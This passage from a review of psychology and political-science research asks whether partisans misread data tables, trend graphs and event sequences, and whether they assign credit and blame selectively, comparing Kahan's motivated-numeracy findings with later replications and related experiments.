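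Kahan and colleagues favour the identity-protective cognition thesis. People depend on the trust and support of the groups they belong to, and some factual claims have become signs of loyalty to one group or another. Being wrong about gun control does an ordinary voter no harm, because one person's opinion changes neither the crime rate nor the law. But if she disagrees with everyone around her about it, she may lose friends, standing or even work. She therefore has a good reason to read evidence in whatever way keeps her in agreement with her group, though she needn't be aware of doing so. When everyone reasons this way, the public as a whole is harmed, because a democracy takes longer to agree on what works. Kahan and colleagues call this problem a "tragedy of the science communications commons".

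They think such cases are rare. Americans are not divided along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and on subjects like that, people who reason better reach better answers.

The table at the start of this section can illustrate how this would make numerate people more divided. It links the ban with less crime, but the shortcuts suggest the opposite. A Republican who opposes the ban gets the answer he hoped for from a shortcut and stops, so he is wrong however good he is with numbers. A Democrat who supports the ban gets an unwelcome first impression and looks again. If she is numerate, she works out the rates and finds that the table supports her view. If she isn't, she may look just as hard and still miss it. Numeracy therefore improves only the Democrat's chances of reading the table correctly. With the headings swapped, it improves only the Republican's. In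 both cases, the two sides end up further apart when they are numerate than when they are not.

When the right answer suited Democrats, less numerate Democrats did much worse than numerate ones. That result supports this account over a simpler one, in which partisans ignore the numbers and tick the answer their party would like. If partisans did that, both groups should have done equally well.

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, accept this description of the mechanism but doubt that it supports the thesis. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight according to whether it suits one's group. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that the mechanism involves motivation to reason, but not motivated reasoning in Kahan's sense. The Democrat in the example has a partisan reason for taking a second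 look, but she then gives the numbers the weight they deserve, like Kelly's Cebes, who found a real flaw because he disliked the conclusion. The Republican made the same mistake that most people make about skin cream.

They also point out that a partisan gap alone doesn't show which of Kahan's two theses is right, since people who can't make sense of the table may fall back on what they already believed. Only the predictions about numeracy distinguish the theses, so it matters a great deal whether other researchers also find that the gap grows with numeracy.

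### The dispute over samples

The finding spread well beyond psychology. In 2020 the journalist Ezra Klein summed it up as "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them." By then several teams had looked for the effect and not found it.

The first dispute was over a conference paper, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017). Its abstract reported a failure to replicate the effect, although the study did find motivated reasoning in general. Kahan objected in emails that a statistics blog published as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). He said the sample was too small and varied too little in politics and numeracy to test his result, and he asked Ballarini and Sloman to withdraw the word "replicate". Ballarini agreed that they should have used another word. Sloman conceded that they had tested few conservatives and that "conceptual replication"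 would have been more accurate, but he stood by the report because each participant had solved more problems than Kahan's had.

Ballarini and Sloman tested 66 students, of whom about 1 per cent were conservative. They gave each student many problems, but the psychologist Mark Brandt explained in a guest post on Kahan's website that extra problems don't make up for having too few people. Extra problems make it easier to detect differences between problems, such as a congenial and an uncongenial one. But motivated numeracy is a claim about differences between people, so testing it requires enough people who are numerate, enough who are not, and enough on each side of politics.

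The objection is about statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. A commenter on the blog post recalled a textbook example. A study with 60 participants finds a statistically significant effect. A second study with 20 participants does not, and its author announces a failure to replicate, although the effects in the two studies are nearly the same size. The second study was too small to tell the effect from chance. The problem is worse for motivated numeracy, because researchers need more data to show that a gap grows than to show that it exists.

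Kahan and Peters replied to their critics in a 2017 paper, and Kahan's group also reported a similar result from a large online sample. They argued that a fair test needs a large sample with the same spread of politics and ability as the American public, and that the replications failed because they used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. That objection is reasonable for a study of 66 students, but it is harder to sustain for failed replications with larger samples.

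### A test with a representative sample

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, sought to answer the objection. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by random sampling from the American population, and confirmed with one of the original authors beforehand that it was representative enough. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study.

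Each participant gave an opinion on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. After a nine-item numeracy test, they read about a study comparing cities with and without a relevant policy. They saw the results in a table with the same four numbers as in 2017, and the researchers randomly varied which conclusion the table supported.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. The coefficient for numeracy was 0.111 for congenial tables and 0.110 for uncongenial ones. If Kahan's account were right, the coefficient for uncongenial tables should have been close to zero.

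The gun control results alone gave no more support for the 2017 pattern. Among participants who saw that topic, the partisan gap was 19 points for those with below-average numeracy and 2 points for the rest. That trend ran in the opposite direction from 2017, although it was not statistically significant. Taxes were the only topic where the gap seemed to grow with numeracy, and that trend wasn't significant either.

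Only about 470 people saw each topic, slightly fewer than saw a handgun table in 2017, so the test on guns alone is no stronger than the original. But identity-protective cognition is supposed to apply to any fact that has become a sign of political loyalty, and across the five topics together the estimated growth was almost exactly zero. The sample also met the original authors' standard, so it is hard to blame this result on sampling.

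Stagnaro and colleagues found a partisan gap of 9.3 points, which shrank only to 8.1 points after they accounted for whether the result matched what a participant already believed about the topic. Separately, participants were about 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the result matched their prior belief. Expectations and political identity therefore both seem to matter, at least as far as a short survey can measure them. Researchers still disagree about whether outcome switching can separate the two.

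The 9-point gap and Kahan's gaps of 25 and 45 points measure different things. Kahan and colleagues predicted the answers of people well to one side of the political scale, whereas Stagnaro and colleagues averaged over the whole sample, including people with weak loyalties. The 2023 figure is therefore a better guide to how much politics affects the public's reading of a table like this one. Politics also matters much less than the difficulty of the task, if the 2017 results are a guide, since most people got the answer wrong even when the table was about skin cream.

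### What other researchers found

Among earlier attempts by other teams, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one that reproduced the growth with numeracy, six that failed to, and three with mixed results. The success was an Australian study by Nurse and Grant about the risks of climate change. The failures include studies by Lind and colleagues on refugees and by Maguire and colleagues on Covid-19, as well as one by Chung and colleagues that paid people for accuracy. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, also found no extra division among highly numerate people. The mixed results include Persson and colleagues' preregistered repeat of the 2017 study, which Glüer-Pagin and Spectre count as a failure.

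In one of the larger failed replications, Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 American online workers six tables each. Two were not political, and the other four covered gun control, Obamacare, automatic enrolment in welfare, and climate change. Participants were more accurate when the right answer agreed with their politics. This gap was no larger among numerate participants, who were more accurate on all the tables.

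An oversight that Baker and colleagues acknowledge weakens this study as a test of Kahan's mechanism. In one of their harder tables, 25 patients who used the cream got better and 7 got worse, while 32 who didn't use it got better and 18 got worse. The cream worked, since 78 per cent of users got better, compared with 64 per cent of the others. But someone who looks only at the first row sees that 25 is more than 7 and gets the right answer by luck. The same was true of all their tables, so participants rarely had to get past a misleading first impression.

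They also wrote easy versions, with round numbers and row totals. In one, 20 of 30 patients who used the cream got better, compared with 15 of 30 who didn't use it. Nearly every way of looking at that table leads to the right answer, yet the partisan gap on the easy political tables was as large as on the hard ones. Kahan's account, in which people stop at a mistaken but welcome first impression, can't explain this. Some participants must have rejected, misunderstood or ignored an obvious result. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because participants spent about a minute on each problem on average.

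Guay and Johnston (2022) ran a larger American study, mainly to test whether conservatives are more prone to motivated reasoning than liberals, and found little evidence that they are. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023) reran the analysis in *A replication of Ideological asymmetries and the determinants of politically motivated reasoning* and tried several variations, such as dropping the control variables and counting skipped numeracy questions as wrong. The gap between congenial and uncongenial results remained in all of them.

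Whether the gap grew with numeracy depended on how the researchers defined "congenial". The gap was significantly larger among numerate participants when the definition used party or ideology, but there was no sign of growth when it used each person's own position on the issue, such as whether they supported a higher minimum wage. These tests overlap and use the same people, so they shouldn't be counted as two findings for growth and one against. The difference fits identity-protective cognition, which concerns group membership rather than policy preference. But Stagnaro and colleagues also used political identity, with a better sample, and found no such growth.

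Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2021), in *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, separated party from policy more deliberately. They asked 417 Americans, 331 of them Republicans, to judge two invented studies of mask mandates in schools. One used the familiar four numbers, and in it infections rose less often in schools with a mandate. The other used new numbers with the rates reversed, so that infections rose in 97 of 116 schools with a mandate (83.6 per cent) and 205 of 274 without one (74.8 per cent).

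Each participant judged one study on each side, so the researchers could calculate individual bias scores. Participants rated the studies from 1 (mandates increase infections) to 6 (mandates decrease infections). The evidence was equally strong in both studies, so a fair reader who rated one 5 should rate the other 2. Someone who rated them 6 and 3 leaned towards masks both times. Bias scores had a correlation of 0.34 with attitudes to mask mandates, and the link was no stronger among numerate people. Nearly all participants were Republicans, so a difference in party can't have produced the link.

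The same team repeated the design in Britain in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), using rules to cut carbon dioxide emissions and two samples of 556 and 1,198 people. The correlation between attitude and bias was only 0.09 in one sample and 0.11 in the other, so attitudes accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in bias, compared with about 12 per cent for masks in America. Both studies recruited extra people with strong views, which tends to raise such correlations, so the link is probably even weaker in the general public. Numeracy didn't significantly strengthen the link in either sample, but more numerate people were better at noticing that the two studies they saw had opposite results. Left-right orientation was unrelated to bias, unlike in the American experiments that sorted people by politics.

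| Study | Topic and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lind and colleagues | Effects of taking in refugees | No growth with numeracy |
| Nurse and Grant | Climate change risks, Australia | Gap, which grew with numeracy |
| Baker and colleagues | Four political topics, 1,202 US online workers | Gap, no growth |
| Persson and colleagues | Preregistered repeat of the 2017 study | Mixed or no growth, depending on who is counting |
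| Hutmacher and colleagues (masks) | School mask mandates, 417 Americans, mostly Republicans | Clear gap by attitude, no growth |
| Guay and Johnston, with the reanalysis by Briggs and colleagues | Abortion, guns, immigration, minimum wage and others, about 1,400 Americans | Gap; growth by party and ideology, none by position on the issue |
| Maguire and colleagues | Covid-19 | No growth |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | Five political topics, 2,355 Americans from a random panel | 9-point gap, no growth |
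| Hutmacher and colleagues (emissions) | Carbon dioxide rules, 556 and 1,198 people in Britain | Small gap by attitude, no growth |

The gap in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial results has appeared in several countries, on many topics and with both easy and hard tables, though its size varies a great deal. The idea that it widens with numeracy now has little support outside the original study, Kahan's follow-up and the Australian experiment. Numerate people seem to be about as partisan as everyone else when they read these tables, but they read them correctly more often.

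It is less clear whether one side of politics is more biased than the other. Baker and colleagues found a larger gap among liberals, but they suspected that their liberal participants held stronger views than their conservative ones, or found the unwelcome tables more threatening. Guay and Johnston found little difference, and in the mask study supporters of mandates were no more biased than opponents.

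### What a wrong answer means

Kahan and colleagues asked participants only which group of cities was more likely to see crime rise or fall. The four numbers in the table determine the answer, so a wrong answer is a misreading of the table. The experimenters did not ask whether participants now believed that handgun bans reduce crime, so the results can't show how far a misreading changes anyone's opinion.

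Participants may not have separated what the data implied from what they thought was true overall. Baker and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn suggesting that people find this distinction hard. People similarly struggle in logic puzzles to accept that an absurd conclusion, such as that whales can walk, follows from the premises. The gap appeared even though Baker and colleagues had told participants to interpret the data in front of them, so an instruction alone may not be enough to make people separate the two.

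The handgun problem is also more open to this confusion than the skin cream problem. In the skin cream story, experimenters divided patients into two groups and treated one of them. In the handgun story, some cities had recently passed a ban and others hadn't, so a confounder could explain the results, but participants could not answer that the study proves little. Later versions made this worse by asking about causes outright. In the mask study, the two ends of the scale were that a mandate leads to more infections and that it leads to fewer.

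By a standard test, a difference as large as the one between 74.8 and 83.6 per cent would occur by chance just under 5 per cent of the time if bans had no effect. A reader who expected bans to fail could also reasonably call that weak evidence. A forced choice can't distinguish people who find the evidence weak from people who think it points the other way, so some of the answers that researchers marked as errors may have come from people who understood the table but were unconvinced by it.

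Baker and colleagues suggest teaching participants to answer only from the data, checking that they have understood, and then seeing whether the partisan gap remains. If it disappeared, that would suggest much of what looks like motivated misreading is people answering the wrong question. If it remained, a motive would be a more likely explanation.

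## Experiments with trend lines and sequences of events

Voters see a line on the news with the presidents marked along it, or they live through one event after another, such as a tax cut, a good month for jobs and then a factory closing. Few ever see a table that sorts cities by policy and outcome. Some researchers therefore show people graphs or sequences of events, which require different skills. A person reading a trend line has to decide when it began to bend and where it would otherwise have gone, while a person learning from a sequence has to remember earlier cases because nobody has counted them.

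The extra realism makes the answers harder to score. Unlike a table showing which group of cities did better, a graph of the real economy doesn't show which president improved it, so researchers can only compare what different people conclude. An invented sequence of events avoids this problem because the experimenter decides beforehand whether the policy has any effect.

### Real graphs and invented parties

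On 5 November 2018, the day before the US midterm elections, Caddick and Rottman recruited 403 people online, about half of them liberals and half conservatives. Each person looked at four graphs of the American economy since 1977. One showed government debt as a share of GDP, and another showed the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Red and blue marked the Republican and Democratic presidencies.

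The researchers showed half the participants the same lines but asked them to imagine an alien society about a thousand years from now, and to judge whether its Zerrick party or its Gnup party ran the economy better. They gave the presidents made-up names, changed the dates, and replaced red and blue with green and orange. If liberals and conservatives disagree only about the American version, the shape of the lines can't explain their disagreement.

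Participants first rated which party was better for the economy overall, on a scale from 1 (strongly Republican) to 7 (strongly Democratic), and then which was better for each of the four measures. With the graph still on the screen, they then judged how each of the six presidents from Reagan to Trump had changed the trend. They chose from 14 descriptions, such as a president turning a neutral trend into a bad one, which the researchers converted to a score from −5 to +5. People who saw the American version also answered the party questions before seeing any graphs.

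Caddick and Rottman analysed 337 of the 403 participants, leaving out people whose stated politics didn't match their recruitment profile and 15 who strongly suspected that the alien data were American. In the alien version, liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.28 standard deviations on which party was better overall, a gap small enough to be chance. In the American version the gap was 2.13 standard deviations, even after everyone had studied the graphs. If the ratings in each group followed a bell curve, a gap that large would put about 98 per cent of liberals further towards the Democrats than the average conservative.

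The regression estimates imply that seeing the graphs narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives from about 3.9 points on the seven-point scale to about 3.1, and that nearly all the movement came from conservatives, who shifted about 0.8 points towards the Democrats while liberals barely moved. That direction makes sense because these four graphs happened to make the Democrats look better. People in the alien version, who didn't know which party was which, also rated the disguised Democrats a little better. Caddick and Rottman looked for a backfire effect, in which evidence against a belief strengthens it, and found none.

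Liberals and conservatives disagreed less when a question referred more closely to the graph. When they judged single presidents, those who saw the American version differed by 0.97 points on the scale from −5 to +5. Those who saw the alien version differed by 0.38 points, which was still statistically significant. Caddick and Rottman suspect that some participants had recognised the American presidents without admitting to strong suspicion, and another 57 did say they had been a bit suspicious. Liberals and conservatives may also differ over what counts as a bad trend, and the alien version still showed that debt was rising, though not whose.

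### What the disguise removes

The contrast between 2.13 and 0.28 exaggerates how much the labels changed people's reading of the graphs. The overall question in the American version was about the economy in general, so a conservative could accept that these four lines favoured the Democrats and still prefer the Republicans because of other things he knew or believed about them. Someone judging the Zerricks and the Gnups had only the four lines to go on. The questions about single presidents are a better guide, because they were about the trend on the screen. On those questions, the American labels widened the gap by about 0.6 points on a scale from −5 to +5. The effect is real but modest, and it comes from a sample that left out moderates and answered on the eve of an election.

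Even this smaller effect could come from either party loyalty or background knowledge, such as knowledge of Congress and the central bank, because the disguise removes both. Someone who knows that Obama took office during a financial crisis can reasonably excuse a line that gets worse in 2009, but someone who thinks the line belongs to an alien chancellor has no reason to. Caddick and Rottman accept that such differences in knowledge could account for their results.

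Disguising the data can show that people who disagree about American presidents would mostly agree if they saw only the trend lines, but not whether loyalty or knowledge divides them once the names are restored. The alien version also doesn't give the correct answer for the American one, because a fair judge of a president should take a financial crisis into account.

Researchers can also create a loyalty that comes with no background knowledge. *Randomly assigned to Team Spain, people still believed biased facts about it* (2026), a summary of a paper in *Psychological Science*, describes an experiment that left out real politics and assigned people to sides at random. People still favoured their side in what they believed. Random assignment means the sides can't have started out with different knowledge, so the design isolates loyalty in a way the alien graphs don't. However, the experiment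 tested beliefs about facts, not judgments about causes.

### Government decisions that change nothing

Psychologists who study how people learn about causes often use a task with an invented medicine. Participants see one patient after another, some treated and some not, and then rate how well the medicine works. If the same share of patients recover with and without it, ΔP is zero and the medicine does nothing, yet many people conclude that it helps. This mistaken belief in a causal link is called a causal illusion. It is strongest when most patients recover and most take the medicine, because treatment and recovery then often coincide by chance.

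According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, people reliably notice when a cause raises or lowers the chance of an outcome, and their ratings follow the strength of the relationship. Their consistent error is to see a relationship where there is none. Researchers have not settled why. Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2026), in *Thinking fast and biased*, found a stronger illusion among people who prefer to trust their intuition, but only when the experimenters, rather than the participants, decided which patients got the drug.

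Blanco, Gómez-Fortes and Matute (2018), in *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes*, replaced the medicine with a government. Participants played a journalist investigating whether a government's actions had done any good in an imaginary country. On each of 40 screens they learned whether the government had carried out an action, predicted whether the country's indicators would change, and then found out. The government acted 20 times, and the indicators changed on 16 of those occasions. It did nothing 20 times, and the indicators changed on 16 of those as well:

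ΔP = 16/20 − 16/20 = 0

Participants then rated how far the government's actions had affected the indicators, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (totally). Everyone did the task twice, in random order, once for a left-wing party and once for a right-wing party, with the same numbers. For half the participants, any change in the indicators was an improvement, and for the other half it was a deterioration. The screens never said what the actions were, so the task tests the effect of political allegiance more than the effect of views on particular policies.

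The first experiment had 88 participants in Spain and the second had 195 in the United Kingdom. In both countries, average ratings for each party fell between 51 and 70, although the data showed no effect. To test whether people's politics affected their ratings, Blanco and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the right-wing party from their rating of the left-wing party, and fitted a line relating the difference to the person's position on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). The table gives the estimates for someone at 1 and someone at 9.

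| | Left-wing participant (1) | Right-wing participant (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, indicators improved | Left-wing party higher by 20.4 | Right-wing party higher by 13.4 (not significant) |
| UK, indicators improved | Left-wing party higher by 12.2 | Right-wing party higher by 28.4 |
| Spain, indicators worsened | Right-wing party higher by 3.5 (not significant) | Left-wing party higher by 16.4 (not significant) |
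| UK, indicators worsened | Right-wing party higher by 10.3 | Left-wing party higher by 2.7 (not significant) |

When things improved, people on each side thought their own party had more of an effect. The evidence is strongest for left-wing participants, since both samples leaned left. Only six of the British participants placed themselves at 9 or 10, so the 28-point estimate is based on few people. Each participant rated both parties, so the pattern can't be explained by one side giving higher ratings than the other.

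### How much of the illusion is real

The overall level of the ratings is less certain than the difference between them. The correct answer is at one end of the scale from 0 to 100, and people tend to avoid the ends of scales. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, note that ratings are lower on a scale from −100 to 100, although that scale may draw answers towards its midpoint of zero. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2024) argues against the one-sided scale. A rating of 59 therefore doesn't mean that a participant was more than half convinced that the government had made a difference.

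The scale should inflate the ratings of both parties about equally, so it can't easily explain why people rated their own side higher. It may even hide some partisanship, because its lowest rating was 0. Someone who thought the other party's actions had made an improvement less likely had to give the same rating as someone who thought those actions had made no difference.

Prior beliefs are a more serious complication. Lee, Chow and colleagues question the usual assumption that participants start these tasks with no idea how the cause and outcome are related. Most people presumably think that a government's actions affect a country, and supporters of a party think that its policies do good. Forty cases are too few to overturn such a belief. By the usual statistical standard, identical rates in two sets of 20 are compatible with a true difference of up to about 25 percentage points in either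 direction. A left-wing participant who expected left-wing policies to work could sensibly still think afterwards that they helped a little. She should be less confident than when she started, but participants weren't asked for a rating beforehand, so we can't tell whether she was.

Blanco and colleagues raise the related possibility that left-wing participants simply treated the left-wing party as their own group. If so, the same result might appear with a favourite hobby or a home country in place of a party.

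### Clearer for credit than for blame

Blanco and colleagues expected the pattern to reverse when the indicators got worse, with each side seeing more of an effect from the opposing party. The reversal was not statistically significant in either country, and they concluded that people fit their causal judgments to their politics when outcomes are good but not when they are bad.

Blanco and colleagues write that left-wing participants in the British group that saw indicators worsen gave higher ratings to the left-wing party, citing a coefficient of −10.3. But the score is the left-wing party's rating minus the right-wing party's, so a negative number means that they rated the right-wing party's effect higher. The group's average rating was also higher for the right-wing party (69.5) than for the left-wing one (63.6), in a sample that leaned left. Left-wing participants therefore seem to have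 blamed the right-wing party more, as the researchers had predicted. Right-wing participants barely distinguished between the parties.

Some of that extra blame may have had little to do with loyalty. The fitted lines imply that a British participant at the midpoint of the political scale would have given the right-wing party about 8 points more credit and about 4 points more blame than the left-wing party. British participants seem to have thought that right-wing governments had more effect in general, so perhaps 4 of the 10 points came from that shared view.

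All eight estimates in the table point in the direction the researchers predicted, including the four for bad outcomes. The two in each row come from the same line, so they shouldn't count as separate findings. The effect was stronger when indicators improved. In Britain, each step to the right on the political scale shifted the comparison between the parties by about 5 points when indicators improved and about 1.6 points when they worsened. In Spain, the figures were about 4.2 and 2.5. Nobody in the Spanish group that saw indicators worsen placed themselves further right than 7, so that group's results provide little evidence about right-wing voters.

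The experiments were too small to reliably detect a weak effect of partisanship on blame. Blanco and colleagues sized the British groups, at about 100 people each, to detect an effect as large as the one they had found for credit in Spain. The British effect for blame was a third of that size, so detecting it reliably would take roughly three times as many people. Partisanship seems to have affected blame less than credit in these tasks, and nobody yet knows whether it affected blame at all.

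Blanco and colleagues suggest this may be because the causal illusion itself is weaker for bad outcomes. They point out that most research has used good ones, such as patients recovering. That explanation doesn't fit the British data well. Participants who saw the indicators worsen gave both parties higher ratings than those who saw them improve, though the difference fell just short of significance. They readily believed that a government had made things worse, but they divided the blame between the parties more evenly than the other group divided the credit. Perhaps voters hold any government responsible for bad results, including their own, as government supporters did in Tromborg's surveys.

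### When people run the economy themselves

Real policies overlap, take time to work, and sometimes hurt before they help, which a sequence of 40 separate records doesn't capture. Caddick (2020) built a task with all three features and let participants control the policies. Caddick did this work in a master's thesis under Rottman, *Motivated Reasoning in a Causal Explore-Exploit Task*, which the two later published as *Motivated Reasoning in an Explore‐Exploit Task* (2021).

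Participants first gave their opinions on 33 policies, and the computer picked the six on which they felt most strongly, for example whether to raise or cut spending on border security. They then watched the government of an imaginary country for ten months before governing it themselves for 140 months. They could switch each policy between its two options as often as they liked, while a single index of the economy rose and fell. The computer decided at random which option was better, so a participant's preferences were as likely to be wrong as right.

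Two policies worked quickly, with half their effect arriving in the first month and three-quarters by the second. Two others had opposite effects in the short and long run. One of these lowered the index by 100 points in each month of use but added 200 over the following nine, much as supporters of a tariff say it will hurt the economy at first and help it later. The last two policies had no effect. Random noise in the index made the policies' effects harder to see. Participants earned a bonus for a strong economy.

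In the first of three studies, with 41 people in the analysis, participants kept the economy on the option they preferred 67 per cent of the time, and 73 per cent of the time for policies that had no effect. They were quicker to change an inherited policy when it was in the setting they disliked. About 29 per cent left unchanged at least one policy that had begun in their preferred setting, compared with 5 per cent for policies that had begun in the other setting.

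People can reach a biased conclusion without misreading a table. Someone who never switches a policy off has no cases without it to compare, so she could read every number correctly and still be unable to learn that the policy was useless. Experiments with invented medicines suggest that this kind of lopsided testing creates false impressions of effectiveness even without politics. Vinas and colleagues let participants decide which patients to treat with a worthless drug. Those who believed that the budget was tight gave fewer doses, and rated the drug as less effective, than those who believed there was plenty of money. A statistical analysis traced the difference in ratings to the difference in doses.

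Participants' final judgments in Caddick's task also followed their preferences. On a ten-point measure of error, they were typically off by 3 points when the option they liked was the better one and by 6 points when it was the worse one. Few participants identified the two useless policies. In the later studies, when participants wrongly picked a winner for a useless policy, they picked the option they had favoured from the start 73 to 79 per cent of the time.

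Some of Caddick's other predictions failed. Kunda's account implies that preferences should matter most where the evidence is ambiguous, so Caddick expected more bias for policies whose short-run and long-run effects conflicted. Participants judged those policies much less accurately, but their preferences made about as much difference as they did for the simpler ones. Caddick suspects that most people noticed only the immediate effect and never realised that the evidence was ambiguous. People without strong preferences were also no more accurate overall than people with them. Their accuracy fell between that of people whose preferences happened to be right and that of people whose preferences were wrong, and those two groups roughly cancelled out because the computer chose the better option at random. The groups might not cancel out in real politics if most people on one side of an issue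 are mistaken.

Participants may have been acting reasonably. Someone who thinks that tighter border security helps real economies, and assumes that the experimenters copied a real economy, has good reason to try that policy first and keep it when the index is noisy. The bonus rewarded a strong economy in every month, so testing a policy they expected to fail could cost them money. Caddick also chose policies that people had strong views about, both on whether the government should adopt them and on whether they would help the economy, because he thought the two would be hard to separate. He suggests that future studies use policies that people expect to harm the economy but favour for other reasons, such as fairness.

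## Experiments on credit and blame for an agreed outcome

People who look at a graph of the economy may disagree about what happened as well as about who caused it. Experiments can remove most of the first disagreement by telling everyone what happened. Typically, respondents read that the economy is doing well or badly and then say how responsible the government is. They don't have to interpret any figures, so a gap between the parties' supporters can't come from misreading a table.

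Some researchers keep the outcome the same and vary what people learn about the officials involved, such as their party. Others keep the government the same and vary at random whether the news is good or bad. In the second design, a short calculation gives the size of selective attribution:

[S(good) − S(bad)] − [O(good) − O(bad)]

S is the average responsibility that the government's supporters assign to it after good or bad news, and O is its opponents' average. Suppose supporters give 7 out of 10 after good news and 6 after bad news, while opponents give 6 and 8. The result is (7 − 6) − (6 − 8) = 3 points. Any difference between the groups that is the same after good and bad news cancels out, so if opponents always rate the government's responsibility 2 points higher than supporters do, the result is zero.

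### Adding a party label

In May 2006, the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked 397 American adults to rank seven public officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. Some respondents saw each official's party, some saw job titles, and some saw both. According to START, a terrorism research consortium that publishes the data, the sample represented the whole country, not just the people the storm hit, because people nationwide had formed opinions about these officials.

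Respondents who saw the party labels put more of the blame on officials from the other party. Everyone judged the same officials and disaster, and the labels were assigned at random, so the labels must have caused the shift. The study was too small to measure the shift precisely, because its 397 respondents were split across at least three versions, with at most about 130 in each. Many respondents also already knew the parties of the most famous officials, so the labels' effect would understate the effect of party itself.

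In *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution*, Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2015) asked a nationally representative sample about blame for the attacks of 11 September 2001. They chose officials whom presidents of both parties had nominated at different times, so they could truthfully tell some respondents that a Democratic president had nominated an official and others that a Republican president had. Partisans again blamed an official differently depending on the president's party, although the official's record was identical in both versions.

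### Changing the facts or changing the culprit

A partisan who hears bad news about her party's government can deny that the news is bad, or accept it and hold someone else responsible. Tilley and Hobolt compared these two responses in January 2009, when Britain had a Labour government and was in the middle of the financial crisis. They ran four experiments, each on a separate sample of roughly 1,500 to 2,000 people, and examined how Labour supporters differed from supporters of all the other parties.

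Two of the experiments tested whether people's view of performance depended on who or what they were told was responsible for it. Respondents read that, according to experts, the economy depended largely on either the government's actions or global changes. They then rated how the economy had changed over the past year, from 1 (a lot worse) to 5 (a lot better). A second version did the same for healthcare, with new drugs and treatments as the alternative to the government. If partisans adjust their view of the facts to protect their side, Labour supporters should have rated the economy more highly after reading that it depended largely on the Labour government's actions.

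In the other two experiments, respondents learned about the outcome and then judged responsibility on a scale from 0 to 10. For the economy, they read that Britain was doing "considerably better" or "considerably worse" than most other countries. In both versions, they also read that economic conditions had deteriorated a lot, because nobody would have believed otherwise. For healthcare, the good news was shorter waiting times and longer lives, and the bad news was hospital infections and growing inequality.

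Judgments of responsibility moved more than judgments of performance. After the bad economic news, opposition supporters rated the government's responsibility 2.2 points higher than Labour supporters did, and after the good news 1.4 points higher. The difference between these gaps, 0.8 points or 8 per cent of the scale, is the measure of selective attribution. The effect was larger for healthcare, where opposition supporters held the government more responsible than Labour supporters did after bad news and less responsible after good news. Views of the economy shifted only slightly. Opposition supporters rated it 0.3 points lower than Labour supporters did after reading that the government was responsible, and 0.1 points lower after reading that it wasn't. In the healthcare version, reading about the government's responsibility made no detectable difference to the gap between the two groups.

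Healthcare was a better test than the economy in this comparison, because economic ratings had little room to change. Among people who read no expert statement, the average rating of the economy was 1.25 for Labour supporters and 1.17 for opposition supporters, on a scale that starts at 1, so most had already chosen the worst answer. Healthcare ratings were near the middle of the scale, and Labour supporters who had read no statement rated the past year 0.6 points higher than opposition supporters did. Partisans seem to see performance differently when the evidence is mixed, even if a sentence about who is in charge doesn't widen the gap between them.

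Among people who read no economic news, opposition supporters rated the government's responsibility for the economy 1.55 points higher than Labour supporters did. Good news left this gap almost unchanged, at 1.4 points, while bad news widened it to 2.2. This suggests that the added disagreement was mostly about blame.

Tilley and Hobolt expected people who follow politics closely to be better at fitting new information to their loyalties. They found that loyalties affected views of responsibility more among people with more interest in politics, but did not find this for views of performance.

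Bisgaard (2019), in *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan‐Motivated Reasoning*, extended this research with four randomised experiments in the United States and Denmark. Partisans on both sides changed their beliefs about the economy to match the facts they read, but then disagreed about who deserved the credit or blame. He had already found this pattern among British voters during the 2007–9 recession. Respondents also differed greatly in how persuasive they found the same arguments, depending on whether the economy was in good or bad shape.

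Asking "How responsible is the government?" may suggest the idea of responsibility to respondents who had never thought about it, and they could then pick whichever number suits their party. Bisgaard therefore also used open-ended questions that mentioned neither the president nor the government. People still gave explanations that fitted the conclusion they preferred. These answers are harder to dismiss as a product of the survey's wording, though respondents could still use them to show support for their party.

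### Covid-19 in the United States

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic let researchers watch selective attribution develop. Graham and Singh surveyed about 600 Americans every Sunday from 8 March to 12 April 2020, while confirmed cases in the country rose from 500 to more than 500,000. Democrats and Republicans made similar guesses each week about the number of cases and deaths, their sense of threat rose by almost the same amount, and they changed their habits at about the same time. But Democrats' blame of Donald Trump rose by 0.79 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 points for Republicans.

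Politicians were assigning blame during those weeks, so voters might just have been repeating what they heard. Graham and Singh tested this with three experiments on American online workers. Each respondent read four short texts about the pandemic, on topics such as deaths and testing capacity. The texts were either all encouraging or all discouraging, and none mentioned the government or any politician. Respondents then said how well the country was handling the pandemic and how responsible the president was. The table shows the difference in answers between respondents who read good news and those who read bad news, as a percentage of the scale.

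| Experiment | Rating of the country, president's party | Rating of the country, other party | President's responsibility, own party | President's responsibility, other party | Selective attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020, Trump, 1,059 people | +16 | +17 | +6 | −7 | 13 |
| October 2020, Trump, 2,504 people | +18 | +17 | +10 | −6 | 16 |
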